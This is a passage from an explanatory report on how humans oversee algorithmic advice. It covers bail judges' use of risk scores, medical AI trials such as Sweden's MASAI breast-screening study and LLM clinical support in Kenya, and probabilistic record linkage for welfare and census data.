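Other overrides are harder to defend. Judges were more likely to be lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards black defendants with the same scores. The tool had no detectable effect on statewide racial disparities, but disparities grew in the courts that responded to it most.

### Comparing judges with the tool at the same release rate

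*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) separates judges' skill at prediction from their leniency. It covers 37,855 cases heard by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. Judges there could legally consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. They jailed 12% of the people the tool would have released and released 54% of the people it would have jailed.

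For each judge, the researchers calculated

misconduct among people the judge released − misconduct if the tool had released the same number

Suppose a judge releases 75 of every 100 defendants, and 12 of the 75 commit misconduct. The tool might recommend releasing 84, but the comparison uses only the 75 with the lowest risk scores. If 10 of those would commit misconduct, the judge's rate is 16% and the tool's is 13.3%, so the judge has chosen worse. A judge who jailed more people than the tool recommended, but always those with the highest scores, would get a difference of zero despite overriding the tool often.

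The researchers used the near-random assignment of cases to judges, as in Kleinberg's bail simulation, to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. Many judges released almost everyone with a low score. The researchers compared misconduct under these judges with misconduct under stricter ones to estimate what would have happened if every defendant below a given score had gone free.

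On average, the judges' choices raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the tool, and 69% did worse than they would have by picking the same number of people at random. The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent crimes or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, so a focus on the most serious risks doesn't explain the judges' worse results.

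The other 10% of judges did better than the tool. That estimate has a standard error of about 6 points, so the true share could be anywhere from almost none to just over a fifth. But the differences between judges weren't just luck. A judge who seemed 1 point worse than the tool in the first half of their cases was, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the second half. Experience, political affiliation and how often a judge overrode the tool didn't predict which judges did well. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

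The randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, had less favourable results for a different tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the trial included 1,891 cases. When the judge saw the tool's recommendation, decisions matched it 70% of the time, but showing it made no significant difference to false positives or false negatives. An earlier analysis by Imai and colleagues also found little effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that the PSA's recommendations alone would have produced more errors than the judge's decisions, because the tool recommended cash bail too often.

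These two results can both be right. The Dane County comparison uses the PSA's recommendations unchanged, so a tool that recommends cash bail too often does badly even if it ranks defendants well. Angelova's comparison adjusts the tool to each judge's release rate, so it tests only the ranking. A court's tool could rank defendants better than its judges do but recommend worse decisions than they would make. In that case, the court should change the tool's cutoff before asking judges to follow it more closely.

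According to Wang and Baiocchi, the Dane County trial also followed only one judge. In the city Angelova studied, the judges' misconduct rates differed so much that no single judge could have represented them all.

Studies without random assignment report better results for risk tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise a meta-analysis of 22 such studies, which found that tools reduced the odds of incarceration by 37% and the odds of reoffending by 15%. If half of defendants would have gone to jail without a tool, a 37% reduction in the odds would lower that share to about 39%. But the reviewers judged that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so the Dane County result is better evidence about that county's court than this average is.

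### What the better judges know

In Angelova's setting, researchers can see much of what the judges knew. The judges usually decided before the hearing, using a written report. The hearing took place by video and generally lasted less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked the defendant no questions. The report included information that the tool did not use, such as the defendant's address, a detailed description of the charges, and a pretrial officer's concerns about mental illness or threats to a victim. Any advantage the better judges had was therefore unlikely to come from meeting defendants.

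The researchers trained one model to predict the better judges' decisions and another to predict the weaker judges' decisions, using only facts that the tool also had. If the judges had followed these models, the two groups would have done almost equally well, and both would have done slightly worse than the tool. In practice, the better judges did better than their model, and the weaker judges did worse than theirs. This suggests that both groups use the facts the tool has in much the same way, but only the better judges gain from information it doesn't have.

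The weaker judges gave too much weight to some of that information. They were less likely than the better judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, although that charge did predict misconduct. In a survey, the weaker judges attached much more importance than the better judges to demographic factors such as race, and less to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

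Events in other cases also affected the weaker judges. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, even though the case revealed almost nothing about the next defendants. The better judges' release rate didn't detectably change. The weaker judges would have decided more consistently without this extra information.

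Two problems complicate these comparisons. The "high-skill" group includes every judge with less than a 90% estimated chance of being worse than the tool, so some of them probably were worse. The better judges also ordered drug treatment and supervision more often. If those measures prevented misconduct, the judges may have been better at managing risk than at predicting it. That would still be a reason to involve a judge, but the judge could order those measures after software had decided whom to release.

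### Targeted and scattered overrides

Private information improves decisions only if people override the machine mainly when it is wrong. The most encouraging evidence that they do comes from a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues, described in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026). Workers who screened calls to a child welfare hotline were less likely to follow incorrect risk scores than correct ones, even though overriding a score required a supervisor's approval.

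Sele and Chugunova's student participants didn't target errors in this way, probably because the model's worst predictions looked plausible. But a wrongly computed score may clash with what a caller has just reported. Screeners who notice this are a safeguard against a malfunction, but they wouldn't necessarily improve on a correctly computed score.

Screeners who are more likely to override wrong scores than right ones can still reduce the number of correct decisions. If 90% of the scores are right, screeners have to be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong score as a right one to increase that number. A lower ratio might still be acceptable if the overrides identify children in serious danger.

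In Allegheny County, Cheng and colleagues studied how screeners affect equal treatment. Lee and colleagues report a 9% gap between the rates at which black and white children's cases went forward, compared with 20% for the algorithm alone. This is evidence that discretion can reduce a disparity, but it doesn't show whether the right children got help. An earlier study by Albright found the opposite effect in Kentucky, where judges were more likely to override the default with harsher bail conditions for black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

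Evidence from hiring is less favourable to human discretion. Hoffman, Kahn and Li compared managers who often overrode hiring recommendations with managers who rarely did. According to Angelova and colleagues, the frequent overriders ended up with worse hires. If managers overrode only when they knew something useful, we would expect the opposite.

The main doubt is whether the managers faced similar applicants. A manager in a town with few good candidates might have to override the recommendation just to fill the job, and would then make worse hires for reasons unrelated to judgment. Even if the applicants were similar, the result would imply that frequent overriders should override less, but not that every override is harmful. A limit on overrides might therefore help in hiring, but it would be harder to justify in Angelova's city, where the better and weaker judges overrode the tool at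 similar rates.

### Experts who barely respond to a score

Lee and colleagues tested whether a score affects experts at all, at a selective American university during the 2022 admissions cycle. They built two models that predicted whom the university would admit. The models used the same method but slightly different historical data, and they were about equally accurate. Yet on a scale of 1 to 10, they gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants, and those scores differed by about two points on average.

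For each applicant, admissions officers saw a score from a randomly chosen model. This avoided an ethical problem, because nobody received a score from a model that the researchers knew to be worse. The random choice also separated the effect of the score from the effects of everything else in the application.

Among applicants whose two scores differed, officers admitted about 4.4% when they saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference could easily be due to chance, and it didn't grow consistently as the scores got further apart. The researchers say their data rule out an effect larger than about one percentage point. But because the university admitted so few of these applicants, an effect of that size would still raise their chance of admission by about a quarter.

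Applicants with higher scores were much more likely to be admitted overall, which the researchers take as a sign that the scores matter to officers. This isn't strong evidence, because the models learned from officers' past decisions, so scores and admissions would rise together even if officers never looked at the scores.

The experiment doesn't show that officers made good decisions, since there is no agreed right answer about whom to admit. They may have ignored the scores, or used them but disregarded small differences. Either habit would protect applicants from arbitrary differences between models, but officers who ignored the scores would also miss useful warnings. The setting also matters, because the university used the score only to help officers decide where to focus, whereas a bail tool is used to recommend whether the judge should release the defendant.

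A randomised trial of student advising at Georgia State University, which Lee and colleagues also describe, offers some evidence that professionals look beyond the score. Advisers plausibly used information from outside the algorithm to target an estimated two-thirds of their interventions. The weaker judges in Angelova's study also used outside information, so professionals who use it often don't necessarily use it well.

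### Blame and feedback

Some of the differences between these results may come from the consequences decision-makers face for their mistakes. In interviews, judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has larger consequences for the judge than jailing someone who would have behaved well. A judge may therefore override a recommendation to release because it is safer for their career, even if the override is a poor prediction of what the defendant would do.

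An algorithm's recommendation can change judges' incentives. Albright studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. One explanation is that judges worry less about making a mistake when they can point to the software's advice.

The sentencing of sex offenders in Virginia may have a similar explanation. The state introduced the score for these cases to allow longer sentences for people with high scores. Judges gained no new authority to shorten sentences, but sentences fell on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have given judges political cover to be lenient, although it may also have convinced them that some offenders were less dangerous than they had thought.

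If judges suffer only for releasing the wrong person, they have little reason to avoid jailing the wrong person. Making them more accountable in this way could increase the total number of errors, which complicates the argument that people take more care when they may suffer for a bad decision.

One-sided feedback could also make judges abandon a good tool. In the city Angelova studied, a judge who followed all the tool's release recommendations would see an estimated 14 of every 100 people released miss court or be arrested. People wrongly jailed on its advice would have no chance to prove it wrong. Even if the tool were better than the judge, the failures could make it look unreliable. This might help explain why Kentucky's judges went back to their old habits.

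Hiring managers get more useful feedback, because they can see how the people they hired perform. But a manager who overrides a recommendation and gets a good employee doesn't learn whether the rejected applicant would have been better. To use feedback to correct bad overrides, an organisation would have to compare the results of overrides with the results of following the software, rather than looking only at memorable successes and failures.

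### Getting used to a tool

Virginia's judges also used the risk scores less over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think this should ease the fear that judges will come to rely too much on software, and it does count against that fear in Virginia. But judges who stop using a good tool also make worse decisions, and when judges' use of a tool changes over time, any single estimate of its effect is misleading.

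Wang and Baiocchi show how the usual trial designs can go wrong. The invented figures below give the share of a judge's decisions that are correct:

| | Sees the tool's advice today | Doesn't see it today |
|---|---|---|
| Has never used the tool before | 76% | 70% |
| Has used it regularly | 72% | 66% |

The immediate effect of the advice is to raise accuracy by 6 percentage points, from 70% to 76%. Habituation then lowers it by 4 points, to 72%, so the lasting benefit of adopting the tool is 2 points. The skilling effect is a loss of 4 points, from 70% to 66%, for a judge who has grown used to the tool and must then decide without it.

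Many trials randomly choose the cases in which a person sees the tool's advice, so the same judge decides some cases with it and others without it. If occasional use changes the judge's habits, the trial compares 72% with the advice to 66% without it. The measured benefit is then 6 points, three times the real benefit of 2, because using the tool has made the judge worse at deciding alone.

The trial can also underestimate how much the tool helps. A judge might learn from the tool which facts predict misconduct and then apply that knowledge in every case. Decisions made with and without the advice would both improve, so the trial would show little difference between them.

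The Dane County trial found no effect, but it randomised cases in this way, so it could have missed a benefit of this kind. Imai and colleagues tested whether seeing the score in one case affected later decisions and found no sign that it did. But they acknowledged that they may not have had enough data to detect such an effect.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial design that estimates each of these effects separately by comparing groups of decision-makers at the same point in the trial. Some groups always have the tool, some never have it, and others gain or lose it at different times. The design requires enough decision-makers to form several groups, so a court with a single judge cannot use it.

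Even these estimates wouldn't explain why people change. Virginia's judges might have grown tired of the scores, as hospital staff come to ignore alarms that go off too often. Or they might have learned that the scores predicted little. Stevenson and Doleac found that even under ideal conditions, predictions explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by checking which recommendations judges stopped following. Tired judges would start ignoring both good and bad advice, while judges who had learned the tool's weaknesses would mostly ignore the bad advice.

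## Clinical trials of machine advice to doctors

Medicine offers a better test of human oversight than bail or welfare does. A biopsy can show whether a suspicious shadow was cancer, and cancers that doctors miss are often found later, so researchers can also learn what happened when nobody acted. Hospitals can also randomly assign patients to different kinds of care. The doctor remains responsible throughout, so these trials test oversight by trained professionals who can reject the machine's advice.

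Most of the trials compare doctors who have the software with doctors who don't. They can show augmentation, but not synergy, because they don't test the software alone. Defenders of giving doctors the software think that beating unaided doctors is enough, since patients would otherwise be treated by unaided doctors. Critics reply that if the software alone would do better than doctors using it, the doctor's involvement harms patients. Software can already do some jobs alone. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a trial of 900 people with diabetes in which a system working without a specialist detected 87.2% of cases of diabetic eye disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without it.

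### Breast screening in Sweden

The largest of these trials is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or an alternative. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the alternative in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*.

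Software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of scans at each score. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. On scans that scored 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, but these marks stayed hidden until the radiologist turned them on, which radiologists were instructed to do at the end of the reading. They were also instructed to recall women with the very highest scores for more tests, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

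| | With software | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings | 82 | 93 |

The radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms.

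Some cancers grow so slowly that finding them does the patient no good. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which tend to be more aggressive. Doctors diagnose these after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of the last screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers set out to show that the software didn't raise the rate by more than 20%, and they succeeded. Lund University's announcement, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, claims "fewer missed cancer cases", but chance could easily explain the difference between 82 interval cancers with the software and 93 without it.

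The trial's sensitivity figures also need careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which was 338 out of 420 (80.5%) with the software and 262 out of 355 (73.8%) without it. Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the group screened with the software. Without it, most of these extra cancers would probably have come to light at the next screening or later, or not at all. Finding a cancer two years early could save a life if the cancer is dangerous, but leads to needless treatment if it is harmless. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, which is reassuring. But as Sánchez notes, the trial didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

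The software placed 655 women in the highest-risk group, and the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of them. Recalling the rest would have sent about 400 more women for tests. Hernström and colleagues take this as a sign that it is important for radiologists to make the final decision. The result shows that recalling everyone in that group would have been a poor rule. But a hospital that wanted the software to decide alone would first choose a better threshold, and MASAI did not test software deciding alone.

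### Radiologists who misjudge the advice

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested a simpler arrangement, in which the software only gives the radiologist a prediction. Professional radiologists judged chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their judgments, but on average the predictions did not. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a later study of AI advice, also reports this result.

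Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the radiologists combining the prediction badly with their own judgment. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of disease, which is odds of 1 to 4. The software then gives a result that is 16 times as likely in patients with the disease as in patients without it. If this evidence is entirely new, the odds should become 16 to 4, or 80%. A radiologist who gives the result half its proper weight multiplies the odds by only 4, the square root of 16, and ends up at 50%. Agarwal and colleagues found this kind of underweighting, known as automation neglect, and *Learning from an Unknown DGP* did too.

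The radiologists also failed to allow for the overlap between the software's evidence and their own. Both assessments were based on the same image, so a shadow that influenced both should have been counted only once. This error makes people respond too strongly to the prediction, while automation neglect makes them respond too weakly, so telling radiologists to trust the software more could correct one error and worsen the other. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists can overcome these errors, a hospital should usually give a case either to the software or to a radiologist without the prediction, and only rarely to a radiologist who has seen it.

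Radiologists' use of advice also changes with experience. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists who used software to look for blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, but by the second year only 12%. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them carefully. Patient deaths didn't change, even though the number of scans each radiologist handled per month nearly doubled. Some radiologists rejected half the flags and others almost none, so unless their patients were very different, some were using the software badly.

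### Language models in clinics

Unlike a mammogram reader, who looks for one disease, a doctor making a general diagnosis must choose among many. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. This is the strongest example for critics who say that the doctor's involvement makes the result worse. But someone had already examined the patients and chosen which facts to record, which is a large part of a doctor's work in a real clinic.

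A trial at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya, tested a language model during patient care. The tool, AI Consult, ran on GPT-4o. It read each note as the clinician typed it and flagged possible mistakes, and the clinician decided what to change. One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that without the tool she would have sent home a child whose condition a specialist later confirmed.

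*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Arora and Singhal, 2025), an early study by Penda and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits with and without an AI decision-support tool. Independent doctors looked for errors. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds* (Muriuki, 2025).

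The randomised trial *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* measured patient outcomes. Researchers randomly gave the tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers, and the 103 officers treated 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients whose officers had the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 whose officers did not (2.0%). After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were an estimated 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

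This result doesn't rule out a useful benefit. Treatment rarely failed in either group, so the tool had few failures to prevent. A trial would need over 21,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.5%, even if it randomised each patient separately.

According to the medical reference service epocrates, reviewers who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated its users' notes, diagnoses and treatment plans as better. Some of that improvement may have been in the writing rather than the care, because a reviewer who reads only the notes can't tell what the clinician overlooked. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a study in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a care plan and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Doctors who examined the same patients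 then judged the plans without knowing which had been through this process, and laboratory tests provided a further check.

In an earlier review of the Kenyan tool, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, doctors examined 1,469 records from 2024 and found harmful recommendations in 115 of them. Of these recommendations, 67 ended up in the final notes, so the clinicians kept out only 42%. But the risks in clinicians' own first drafts were fully resolved in 118 records, so the tool may well have done more good than harm.

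### When the advice is wrong

Researchers can test more directly whether doctors catch a model's errors by planting some. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model. For one group, the researchers put serious errors into the model's advice on three of the cases. That group reasoned less accurately than the other, although every participant had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. The course may still have helped, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group without advice, so it can't show how many of the mistakes the doctors would have made anyway.

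In an experiment with 27 radiologists, experienced readers did better than inexperienced ones when given wrong advice, but were still much less accurate than when the advice was right. They rated mammograms after seeing suggestions presented as coming from AI. The most experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The researchers made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

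Software can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the software missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the software and 39% with it. Because the study also tested readers unaided, the drop suggests that the missing prompts did harm. However, the study was small and included an unusually high share of cases that the software got wrong.

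The same problem could have affected MASAI on a large scale, because most scans went to only one radiologist, who already knew that the software had rated the risk as low. If that had made readers careless, interval cancers should have increased. The trial found no sign of an increase, which is good evidence that low-scoring scans can safely get less human attention, at least with that software and those readers.

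### Colonoscopy after routine use of AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspected growths on the screen. Sánchez reviews a trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of examinations with the software and 40.4% without it.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors' unaided performance changed after they began using AI software. Four Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021, then used it on some days and not others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it in the three months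 afterwards.

The study compares different periods, and the software was not the only thing that changed between them. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that doctors might have found fewer adenomas because they were busier and more tired. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits.

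Other details support these doubts. Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, lower than before it arrived. A heavier workload could explain this, since it would reduce detection with or without the software. The fall in examinations without the software was concentrated among the five female doctors, whose rate went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%. An unusually high starting rate will often fall by chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination didn't change, though these are rare, so a small study could miss a real decline.

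*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no lasting loss of skill. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI software, then with it, then without it again. The figures below are the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before | With software | After its removal |
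|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only clear change was that the inexperienced doctors improved while they had the software. These results don't contradict the Polish ones, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill might disappear once the software is gone. That would be of little use to a hospital that plans to keep the software but needs its doctors to spot what it misses. The inexperienced doctors were also gaining practice throughout the trial, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

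### Why MASAI did better

The results may differ because some advice is easier to check. A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at that spot, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez offers this as a hypothesis, and it fits the good results in mammography and colonoscopy and the poor result with GPT-4. No trial has tested it by giving doctors the same advice in both an easy-to-check and a hard-to-check form.

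Having doctors judge the case first isn't enough to stop them from accepting bad advice. The Kenyan clinicians wrote their notes before the tool commented on them, and still accepted more than half of its harmful recommendations. MASAI's radiologists looked at the scan before seeing the software's marks, but they already knew the risk score. The researchers wanted the score to make them more suspicious of high-risk scans and less likely to raise false alarms on low-risk ones. In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the software's result. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a scan with a high enough score went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Hernström and colleagues report that the radiologists in that discussion could see the software's findings. This method also did better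 than ordinary double reading, so software can help without influencing the first reading, although two radiologists still had to read every scan.

MASAI saved work by using software to assign a second reader to only the riskiest tenth of scans. Assigning second readers this way can't explain the additional cancers found, because the standard group had two readers for every scan. The extra detections probably came from the software's scores and marks, or from readers being less tired. A hospital that copied the sorting but left out the marks might save as much work without finding more cancers.

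MASAI also does not show whether radiologists' skill will last. The same 16 radiologists read scans for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group to read for. As in Wang and Baiocchi's example of the judges, any loss of unaided skill would have made the software look better than it was. This distortion could be large. In the Polish colonoscopy data, detection after the software's introduction was 2.9 percentage points higher on days with it than on days without it, but still 3.1 points lower than before it arrived. Researchers could check for this problem in MASAI by comparing the standard group's detection rate with the same radiologists' rate before the trial.

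## When software can reconcile scattered records

Software that joins records from different files can settle the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to a person, much as software in the Swedish breast-screening trial decided which scans needed a second reader. Automation has an advantage here because no caseworker could search millions of records by hand.

Suppose a welfare agency is deciding whether a woman qualifies for a benefit. Its own file lists her as Catherine Jones. The tax office has her married name and a different spelling, Katherine Reid, and a hospital still has the address she left two years ago. To get one account of her circumstances, the agency first has to work out which records are hers. Statisticians call this record linkage, which means deciding whether records in different files refer to the same person or thing.

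Records of the same person often disagree even when nothing about the person has changed. Census takers counted St Louis twice in 1880, and nearly 46% of first names did not match exactly between the two counts, according to *How Well Do Automated Linking Methods Perform?* (Bailey, Cole and colleagues, 2020). The paper also compares two digital versions of the 1940 US census, in which transcribers had read the surname differently in 25% of records.

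If two files both contain a reliable identity number, linking them is straightforward. Otherwise software has to compare details that only partly identify someone. When ONS, the UK's statistics office, linked the 2021 census of England and Wales to an NHS patient list, it used names, sex, date of birth, address and several postcodes, including the person's postcode a year earlier.

### Whose record it is and which value is true

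Correctly linking a person's records doesn't establish which of two conflicting values is true. Germany plans to base its 2031 census almost entirely on government registers, and its statistics office expects about 10 million cases in which the linked registers give one person more than one address. In *The Illusion of an Automated German Census*, Schnell and Weiand (2026) doubt that the registers can resolve many of these cases. For example, a student who has moved to another city may still be registered at their parents' home. The other registers may not have the new address either, so software could link all of the student's records correctly and still place the student in the wrong city.

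Two conflicting values can also both be right. European guidance for the next round of censuses counts people where they usually sleep, whereas Germany's last two censuses counted them where they should legally have been registered. A file that lists someone as a foreign national may have been correct until they became a citizen, and an annual income of £26,000 doesn't show that someone earned £1,000 every fortnight. An agency that treats every difference as an error, or as a lie, will make mistakes even if it links every record correctly.

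The remedies also differ. When two different people's records have been joined (a false match), the agency has to separate the records. To correct a wrong address, it needs evidence from outside the files, such as a tenancy agreement.

### How software scores a pair of records

Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published the standard method in 1969. The software compares two records field by field, using two probabilities for each field:

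- *m* is the probability that the field agrees if the records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because people move and clerks make typing errors.
- *u* is the probability that the field agrees if the records belong to different people, which would be a coincidence.

As *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) explains, two records of one person almost always share a birth year, while records of two different people rarely do, so a shared birth year is strong evidence of a match. Analysts seldom have enough pairs with known answers to calculate *m* and *u* directly, so they usually use an algorithm that alternates between estimating which pairs match and recalculating *m* and *u* from those estimates.

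A field that agrees adds log₂(*m*/*u*) to the pair's score. A field that disagrees adds log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), which is normally negative. Each extra point doubles the odds that the records match. Here is a pair that agrees on surname and birth year but not on postcode:

| Field | Result | *m* | *u* | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | Agrees | 0.95 | 0.01 | +6.57 |
| Birth year | Agrees | 0.98 | 0.0125 | +6.29 |
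| Postcode | Disagrees | 0.8 | 0.001 | −2.32 |
| Total | | | | +10.54 |

A score of about 10.5 multiplies the odds of a match by about 1,490, so the final odds depend on what they were before the comparison. Tokle and Bender point out in *Record Linkage* that two files of *n* records each produce *n*² possible pairs, of which at most *n* are matches if neither file has duplicates. With a million records in each file, at most one pair in a million is a match. Multiplying those odds by 1,490 gives only about 1 in 670, so these two records almost certainly belong to different people.

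If the postcodes had agreed, that field would have added 9.64 points instead of subtracting 2.32. The total would be about 22.5 and the odds of a match about 6 to 1, so roughly one such link in seven would still be wrong.

The software links pairs that score above an upper threshold and rejects pairs that score below a lower one. A person inspects the pairs in between, a step called clerical review. Suppose an agency wants to link pairs that are at least 99% likely to match and reject those that are less than 10% likely. With a million records in each file, the thresholds would be about 26.6 and 16.8. The software would reject the pair in the table, but a reviewer would see the pair that agreed on all three fields. If that pair's first names also agreed, with the same *m* and *u* as the surnames, its score would rise to about 29 and the software would link the records without review.

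In practice the software compares only records that already have something in common, such as a postcode and the first letter of the surname, rather than all trillion pairs. This shortcut, known as blocking, saves time and improves the starting odds. If blocking on other fields left one true match in every 1,000 pairs, the score of 10.5 would give odds of about 3 to 2 in favour of a match. But the software might never compare the two records of someone who has moved or changed their name, and no reviewer would see that pair.

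Adding up the weights also assumes that the fields agree or disagree independently. Twins violate this assumption because they share a birth date, a surname and often an address, and the method counts each agreement as separate evidence of a match. Using a single *u* for all surnames is also misleading, since two strangers are much more likely to share a common surname than a rare one. Some software adjusts for this.

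### How often automatic links are wrong

Bailey and colleagues tested four widely used linking algorithms, two of them in two versions. The researchers used them to look for 42,869 boys from Ohio and North Carolina birth certificates in the 1940 census, matching on name, age and state of birth. Trained reviewers then judged the results without knowing which links an algorithm had chosen. They rejected 15% to 37% of the algorithms' links, depending on the algorithm.

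A strict version of one algorithm had the lowest error rate, and a looser version of the same algorithm had the highest. For every 100 boys, the strict version made 28 links, of which about 24 were right. The looser version made 46, of which about 29 were right. Loosening the rules added about 5 correct links and 13 wrong ones. An agency that reported only how many people it linked would count this as a big improvement.

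The reviewers could have been wrong to reject some of these links, so the researchers also built an artificial data set with known answers and simulated spelling and age errors. Most algorithms did slightly better on it, but their error rates were similar and the same algorithms did best.

Reviewers who linked the boys by hand found matches for 45% of them. Checks against independent genealogical work suggest that about 4% of those links were false. Human judgment did much better here than in Meehl's comparisons of clinicians with formulas, but these reviewers had unusual advantages. They had about 30 hours of training and weekly feedback on their accuracy, could use middle names where available, and were told to reject any link they were not certain of. Two people judged each case, and three more reviewed it if the two disagreed.

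The false links were more common among boys whose parents had shorter names, which in these data suggests a poorer family. With some algorithms, they also made sons' incomes look up to 20% less closely tied to their fathers' than they were, because the income of a stranger wrongly linked to a father has little to do with the father's.

*The Impact of Data Linkage Errors on Health and Social Research* (Monchka, Gedara and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 publications on linkage errors and found that 11 reported considerable effects on the results. False matches made effects look smaller, while missed matches made estimates less precise and left out some groups more than others. Researchers may be more likely to write about linkage errors where they matter, so the proportion may be lower among all studies using linked data.

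Modern records can give much better results than old census pages. In Rio de Janeiro, Coeli, Saraceni and colleagues (2021), in *Record linkage under suboptimal conditions for data-intensive evaluation of primary care*, linked a register of about 1.7 million benefit applicants to health, hospital and death records. Only 56.5% of the benefit records had a social security number. The software first applied strict rules, then scored the remaining records by the probabilistic method, and eight trained reviewers judged the doubtful pairs. No more than about 1% of the automatic links were false. The reviewers' results were as follows:

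| Benefits register linked to | Doubtful pairs accepted | Accepted pairs that were wrong | Rejected pairs that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family health register | About half | 0.4% | 3.0% |
| Hospital admissions | 78.6% | 3.9% | 1.2% |
| Deaths | 16.9% | 2.6% | 0.3% |

The reviewers made more false matches than the software in two of the three linkages, but they reviewed only the pairs the software could not settle. Their true error rates may be higher than measured, because the people who checked their work knew the reviewers' decisions.

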